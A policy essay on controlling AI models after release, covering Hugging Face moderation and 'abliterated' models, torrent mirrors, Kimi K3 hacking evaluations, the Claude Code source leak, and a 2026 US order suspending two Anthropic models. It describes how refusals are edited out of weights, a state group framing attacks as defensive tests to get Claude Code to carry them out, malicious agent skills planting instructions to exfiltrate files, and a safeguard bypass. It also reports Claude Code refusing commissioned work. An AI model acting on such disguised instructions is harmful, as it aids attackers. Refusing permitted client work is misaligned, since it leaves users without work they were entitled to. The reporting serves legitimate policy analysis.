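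### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face bans sexual content created without the subject's explicit consent, but it does not ban models that imitate real people. It has often acted only after journalists complained. In July 2025, Transformer, a publication about AI, sent it a list of models for making deepfake pornography. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the people who had uploaded the most. Most of those users still had accounts in June 2026, when Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many similar tools on the site. A month later, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) described another investigation, in which most of the models would generate non-consensual deepfakes.

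Hugging Face has also been inconsistent about which models it removes. It took down models that could make Xi Jinping appear to sing, but kept models that did the same for Joe Biden (404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*).

Some of this inconsistency comes from the nature of models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that an AI system can both contain objectionable content and be an open-ended tool. The harm depends on what the user asks for, as with the "nudify" apps that Apple and Google missed, so a moderator cannot judge a model without running it.

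The problem is even harder when somebody has altered a model to remove its safeguards. A common method is "abliteration", which builds on a 2024 study by Andrew Arditi and colleagues. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern that largely determined whether it refused. Anyone with the weights can edit them, without further training, so that the model no longer produces that pattern. The model then answers most requests it would have refused. A free tool called Heretic automates the editing.

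Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. But a model whose safeguards have been removed was not necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the safeguard-removal tool Heretic, says the process just turns a model into "an answering machine".

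In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The altered version's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, the site still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The site also still hosted a different uploader's version, although it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its creators said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

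Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing ready-made versions to everyone. This difference is the best argument for stricter moderation. Removing all 6,500 models from Hugging Face would barely affect skilled attackers, but people who can only download and run a finished model would have to look elsewhere.

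Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, because the leading American models refused to help (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

### Torrent mirrors

Some users expect Hugging Face to remove more models and have started making backups. One project, Pirate Face, turns Hugging Face models into torrents that it claims nobody can take down. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises more than 669,000 eligible models, but a model can be eligible without anyone having backed it up. The torrents also download directly from Hugging Face. Most of the popular models on Pirate Face's front page had between one and nine people sharing a copy. Only one person was sharing the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If Hugging Face removed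 that model and that person switched off their computer, the torrent would stop working until somebody else with a full copy joined.

Pirate Face publishes Hugging Face's own fingerprint for each file, so people who download weights from strangers can check that nobody has altered their copy.

LibreAGI is much smaller and open only to members. On 30 November 2026 its catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes (Park 2026, *LibreAGI*). Of these, 30 were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and 23 had been modified to remove refusals. Members earn credit for sharing files, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy. If LibreAGI closes, anyone could recreate the torrents from its public catalogue, but they would still need people who had kept the files.

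Park confirmed that the fingerprints in the catalogue matched the files on Hugging Face, but could not check whether members were sharing them. All the original models were still freely available on Hugging Face the next day.

The mirrors have not yet had to replace anything. They also mostly list models whose licences already let people share them, so copyright owners have had little reason to object. The mirrors show that volunteers can organise backups with few resources, but the LLaMA leak is better evidence that weights survive when their owner wants them removed. If few people have downloaded an obscure model, removing it from Hugging Face might still make it permanently unavailable.

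### Copying weights and running them

The size of a weights file depends on the number of parameters in the model and the number of bits used to store each one. Developers often use 16 bits, but people can usually compress a model to about 4 bits per parameter with only a modest loss of quality. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than LibreAGI's whole catalogue but fits on an ordinary external drive. Someone with a gigabit-per-second connection can download the file in just over three hours.

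Running the model is much harder. To run at a useful speed, it needs all its weights in the fast memory of specialised chips. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, the weights alone fill 17.5 chips, so the user needs at least 18. In practice they need more, because the chips must also store the text being processed. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips.

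| Model | File at 4 bits a parameter | Download at 1 gigabit a second | 80-gigabyte chips for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, smallest (7 billion parameters) | 3.5 GB | 28 seconds | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion) | 13.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | 1 |
| LLaMA, largest (65 billion) | 32.5 GB | About 4 minutes | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | 1,400 GB | 3.1 hours | 18 |

The smaller models in the table need so little memory that a good home computer can run them. Few individuals own enough chips to run Kimi K3, but they can rent them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 24 chips cost $72 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. The data centre's owner could, however, ask who the gang was or cut off its access. Alternatively, the gang could keep most of the weights in cheaper memory on its own machines and accept much slower answers.

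Most people who use Kimi K3 will get it from a company that hosts it, even though anyone may download the weights. Because the weights are public, many companies can compete to host the model, and no single provider can withdraw it as OpenAI or Anthropic can withdraw their own models.

### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Alibaba and Huawei quickly made it work on their own chips, so users could run it without American chips.

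The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities before the weights came out. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test measured how well models could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

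The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. No one was defending the network, so these results show what the models could do to a small, poorly protected company.

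AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, therefore caution that the results do not compare Kimi K3 with closed models as customers normally get them. The difference in usefulness to a criminal may be smaller than the difference in scores, because the closed models would often refuse with their safeguards on.

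In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which Axios described as nearly as good at hacking as American models. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Anthropic later found that GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and that, in a separate test with its safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. American companies therefore cannot count on keeping these abilities to themselves for long by keeping their weights secret.

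They may even have helped their rivals unintentionally. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have and of distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*).

Officials had already considered restricting Chinese models in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations with which Americans need a licence to trade controlled goods and technology. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing the companies would have effectively barred Americans from using their models without a licence. The administration also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted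 liability for any breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kimi K3 revived interest in such measures, and by late July a ban looked possible.

Much of the American industry opposed a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter urging the government not to impose one, and OpenAI and Google signed after its publication, but Anthropic did not (Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Many of the signatories had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and cloud companies can charge for hosting open ones. A ban could also hurt their customers, because Chinese open-weight models are often cheaper than closed American ones.

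In August the White House completed a framework for cooperating with developers before they release powerful models. The unpublished text states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. An official told Axios that limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, and was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases.

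China may restrict its own models first. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export limits on AI technology, including open weights. Such limits could stop Chinese companies from publishing future models, which no American law can do directly.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models. It found that American businesses already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations include building a competitive American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. A ban adopted now would have to deal with copies that American companies already have, many of them unknown to the government.

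### The January 2025 rule on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the US government's only general licence requirement for model weights, would not have applied to Kimi K3. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that rate during training, 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach the threshold. The largest of the original LLaMA models used less than a hundredth of the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, so a model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.5 × 10^23 operations.

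The rule exempted open-weight models of any size because officials judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

The rule would have been useful mainly against theft and private transfers. Companies with the most advanced closed models already had strong commercial reasons to prevent both, but the rule would have added security standards for weights they stored abroad. Nobody knows how well it would have worked, because the Trump administration abandoned it on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were to take effect.

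## The Claude Code leak and the control of agent scaffolds

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, an agent that programmers use to write and fix software. This exposed the scaffold, but the weights of the Claude models stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had many of the copies removed from GitHub. By then a programmer had begun rewriting the scaffold, and several other coding agents were available for free.

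### What a coding agent's scaffold contains

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. "Harness" is another word for a scaffold. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why a program crashes. The scaffold then works roughly like this:

1. It assembles a prompt from Anthropic's standing instructions, the programmer's notes about the project, the request itself and a description of the available tools.
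2. It sends the prompt to a hosted Claude model, which returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. Claude Code has 43 tools.
3. It checks the request against permission rules, which can forbid an action, require the programmer's approval or allow it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that prohibitions take priority, and that in one mode an automatic classifier reviews actions instead of the programmer.
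4. If the request passes, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to its record of the session and returns to step 2.

The scaffold also manages memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and *SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports that Claude Code summarizes the earlier part of a session when the record reaches about 80% of that limit. Claude Code also keeps notes for later sessions. For large jobs, it can start more agents, up to 1,000 in one workflow, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026).

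A working scaffold can be as small as Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline with about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Its developers report that, on a standard set of programming problems, it scores in the same range as scaffolds thousands of times longer. Barbaste and colleagues caution that developers measured these scores themselves, with different models and at different times. They find that the extra code in commercial products mostly provides safety checks, recovery from errors, cost control and support for add-ons.

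### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It normally uploads only the finished program, which is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links the finished program to the original source code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build tool creates this file by default and that Anthropic's settings did not exclude it from the upload. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. Anyone could download the archive, which contained about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files.

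Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, had posted a link on X by 4:23 a.m. New York time, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). Copies spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked.

The leak was the second such accident. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025. In March 2025, GitHub applied a takedown notice from Anthropic to 438 repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects (GitHub, 2025).

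### 8,100 repositories, then 97

In 2026 Anthropic's lawyer named one repository that held the leaked code and said that most of its forks infringed to the same extent. As with Meta's notice about LLaMA, GitHub therefore disabled the whole network, which this time had more than 8,100 repositories. Some reports mistakenly describe these as 8,100 takedown notices.

Many of the disabled repositories contained nothing from the leak. Anthropic keeps a public Claude Code repository with examples, documentation and add-ons, and people who had forked it found their forks disabled. One person had only edited an add-on, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said this was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it.

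*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of what GitHub had disabled. GitHub could then restore the others. Notices that affect many repositories are common on GitHub. In 2025 it processed 2,661 of them, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

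The takedown made direct copies harder to find but did not eliminate them. Barbaste and colleagues based their July 2026 analysis of Claude Code on what they call "a circulated source snapshot".

### Claw-code

Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer and one of Claude Code's heaviest users, had the leaked code on his computer, and his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him. Before sunrise, he used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core features in another programming language, Python. He published the result as claw-code. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), he reported that 50,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it within two hours.

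Anthropic could demand the removal of copies, but a rewrite was much harder to challenge. Copyright protects how code is written, not what it does, so a competitor may write different code that does the same thing. Companies that wanted to be legally safe used a "clean room", in which one team studied the original and described what it did, and a second team that had never seen the original wrote the new program. This was slow and expensive for a large program, but with AI tools one person can produce a first version overnight.

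Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but he had studied the leaked code himself, and his session with Codex began by reading the original's structure, so the people and tools that wrote the new code had also read the old. A close translation into another programming language may count as an adaptation, which copyright covers. Jenkins reviews cases in which American courts let companies copy code to make compatible products, but finds no precedent for a rewrite by AI. As of late April, nobody had tested claw-code's status in court.

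Anthropic's own copyright in Claude Code is uncertain too, because its staff reportedly used Claude Code to write about 90% of the program. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The applicant had listed a machine as the sole author, so the ruling does not settle whether copyright covers an AI model's output that programmers direct, select and edit. If parts of Claude Code have no human author in the legal sense, Anthropic has no copyright in those parts. Claw-code's developers would have the same problem if somebody copied their work.

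heise online's *Claude Code Leak* concludes that companies can probably no longer protect software just by keeping its source code secret. Claw-code is weak evidence for that. Jin acknowledged that his first version was "not yet a full runtime-equivalent replacement", and the commands he listed for it mostly printed summaries of its own contents. Developers later rebuilt it in another language, Rust. By June it had more than 193,000 bookmarks, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary*. But in *Claw Code*, a description of the project from that month, the maintainers called it "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and recommended other tools for real work.

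A perfect rewrite of Claude Code would still need a model. UltraWorkers tells users of its *Claw Code* to supply an access key from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and a Claude subscription does not work in place of a key. If they use Claude, Anthropic gets paid and can end their access.

### Fake copies

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake copies on GitHub that installed malware. One program, Vidar, stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another, GhostSocks, let the criminals route their traffic through the victim's computer. Some of the fakes appeared near the top of Google's results for people searching for the leaked code.

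Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The criminals behind the malware had probably been running the same scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 other products, so the leak gave them a new lure. When GitHub removed a fake repository, they opened another account.

### What changed in the following months

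The leak let competitors see dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. It also exposed a defence against distillation, in which Claude Code added fake tool descriptions to its traffic to make that traffic less useful for training other models. Competitors who know about the fake descriptions can try to filter them out.

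Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the agents in April and July 2026 and found that competitors were increasingly imitating Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex could import Claude Code sessions and settings, and it had adopted Claude Code's names for "hooks", the points at which users can insert their own commands. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could read Claude Code add-ons. But Anthropic documents its hooks and add-on format publicly, so competitors could have copied both without the leak. Nobody has shown that a rival product improved because of the leaked code.

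In November 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of its models for some kinds of copying. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that the restrictions also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. Developers quoted in Constantin's (2026) *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* complained that Claude Code was refusing work that clients had commissioned. A provider can therefore make copying harder for its own customers, but a refusal by Claude would not have stopped Jin, who used a competitor's agent.

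### Are scaffolds worth restricting?

Controlling scaffolds would do little to stop determined users. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex, and Barbaste and colleagues print a 90-line scaffold that anyone can copy. Chinese companies also have their own coding agents. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) names four that stood to gain after Beijing in July described Claude Code as a security back door.

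In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group built its own framework around Claude Code and got the model to carry out attacks by presenting them as defensive security tests. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The group broke into a small number of its targets. It had to check the model's output, which sometimes included made-up results.

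The group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, so restricting them would hardly have slowed it down. But the model was hosted, and Anthropic detected the campaign in September. By its own account, it spent about ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and warning the affected organisations. The response came too late for those already breached, and the group could have tried again with new accounts or another company's model. The developers of the open-source tools, however, had no way to stop the group from using them.

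There is a better case for keeping specialised scaffolds secret. Analysts thought the campaign was new in how the group coordinated ordinary tools, which it did through its framework. Better scaffolds also make models more capable. Barbaste and colleagues cite a system that started with little more than a command line and automatically improved the scaffold until the agent solved 71.9% of a standard set of programming problems. The improved scaffold also worked with other families of models. Secrecy might therefore delay people who lack a good scaffold, but this experiment suggests that they could soon generate one.

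### Registries of agent add-ons

Many users extend their agents with add-ons from public registries, whose operators can refuse or remove harmful add-ons. A common type is the skill, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the scaffold loads when a task needs it. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied support skills.

OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has a registry called ClawHub, which at first let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish a skill. In February 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills there and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Most belonged to a single campaign. They were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check every skill. ClawHub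 blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and puts warnings on suspicious ones.

OpenClaw's developers warned that scanning would not catch everything. A skill can do harm with instructions in ordinary English, such as telling the model to send private files to a stranger, and a scanner that looks for known malware may miss them. Like an app that has passed review, a skill can also fetch something harmful from a server after the check. Agents also read many files that no add-on registry screens. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a worm that spread in June 2026 through poisoned code repositories and AI coding tools.

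Screening add-ons still has an advantage over removing leaked code. When one copy of Claude Code's source disappeared, people who wanted the code looked for another. But hardly anyone who installs a cryptocurrency tracker wants the malware inside it, so if ClawHub blocks the skill, users have no reason to look for it elsewhere.

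## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's hosted models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, relying on the company's control over the models it hosted. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either model.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted institutions use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software.

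Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

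At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export either model or release it to a foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

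Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned worldwide the next day.

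### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad, because an online service can usually estimate a user's country from their internet address. But the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and an internet address doesn't show nationality. A Spanish student in Ohio on a student visa, for example, could not lawfully use Fable 5 even though an American classmate could. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

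Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many people reach a model through another company's software. If a Texan firm connects its customer-service program to Fable 5, Anthropic can see that requests come from the firm's account, but not whether the employee typing them is a US citizen or an engineer from India on a work visa. The firm would have to check its staff, and perhaps its customers.

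The partial exemption of 26 June avoided this problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company may have needed some of them to fix the safeguards.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the order as a last resort against a company that had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks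 said the bypass made Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It later tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. They included its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Lutnick had no power to switch off. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

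Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the bypass that Amazon found.

The government had better reason to worry about the next one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. It also says that somebody will probably find a general way past such safeguards eventually. But people could get past the safeguards on other companies' models too, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those with comparable hacking abilities.

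That made some people suspect a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by explaining publicly what the threat was and how a company could remove it.

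### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

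- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both apply only to exports of items that the department controls. Rozenshtein considers three things the department might have meant to control. The weights are the clearest candidate because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the servers when a customer uses a hosted model, so a rule on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees.

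A model's answers might also qualify as controlled technology, for example if an answer helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answer, and he did not identify which controlled items the models would help anyone make or use.

The order cut off access to the hosted models. BIS's 2014 opinion that using hosted software is not an export was in line with its opinions from 2009 and 2011, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees the answer but none of the weights or code.

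The government could reply that access lets a rival distil the model. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because American AI companies often complain about distillation, and it may be easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the risk could more easily justify limits on heavy users than a ban on a foreign student who wants help with an essay.

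The order was also unusually broad. Section 744.22 concerns named countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public as section 4817 requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending in the Senate at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. The Senate sponsors were more cautious, writing in Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote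 Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 law does not "explicitly" address remote access. Congress sometimes clarifies a power that an agency already has, so the bill supports the objection without proving it.

A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech could have produced a ruling on the order. The American company, which had employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act, and that a model and its answers are arguably "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

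Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral. As in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, the government changed course before the courts settled the matter. BIS's rule on rented computing power works by licensing chips, so it leaves open whether access to a model is an export.

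### How well the order worked

The order stopped even determined users from reaching the two models. Nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners had the weights, so users had no copy to mirror. None of the controls described so far on copied software took effect so completely within hours. The closest parallel is TikTok's shutdown in January 2025, which also worked because the app depends on the company's servers.

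Determined users could use several other models to find the flaws described in Amazon's report, but they probably could not match the full abilities of Mythos 5. Even Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model when it came out in July, was well behind the best closed models at hacking. But the order also took Mythos 5's abilities away from approved defenders, and few attackers would have had the model anyway, since Anthropic had given it only to selected partners.

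Ordinary users lost Fable 5 at the same moment. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, and many users could keep working with it and get slightly worse results.

Anthropic used the 18-day delay to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about bypasses. These are real gains, but the government might have obtained them without a shutdown if the two sides had agreed on how serious the problem was.

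The burden on lawful users was heavy for such a short period. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Anthropic's restricted models through Project Glasswing to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the new models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The US National Security Agency, which had been testing Mythos, also lost access, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*.

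Some of the harm continued after the order ended. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 then passes them to Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at routine work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The government also published no criteria for imposing or lifting such an order. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that its customers have no protection. In a letter that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released on 3 August, five senators asked for public standards and warned that customers would otherwise avoid building important systems on American models.

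### Did users move to open-weight models?

Many critics predicted that the order would help open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, because no government can switch off a copy that a customer already holds. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order led foreign governments and businesses to treat dependence on American AI as a risk. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, makes a similar point in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, listing encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls drove buyers to foreign alternatives.

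Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it by contrasting it with models that "can suddenly become unavailable". *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the order can at most have affected when and how the company launched it.

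The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tracked each company's share of the text developers sent to models there. The third row of the table is the sum of its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
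| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Five Chinese companies, including Z.ai | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

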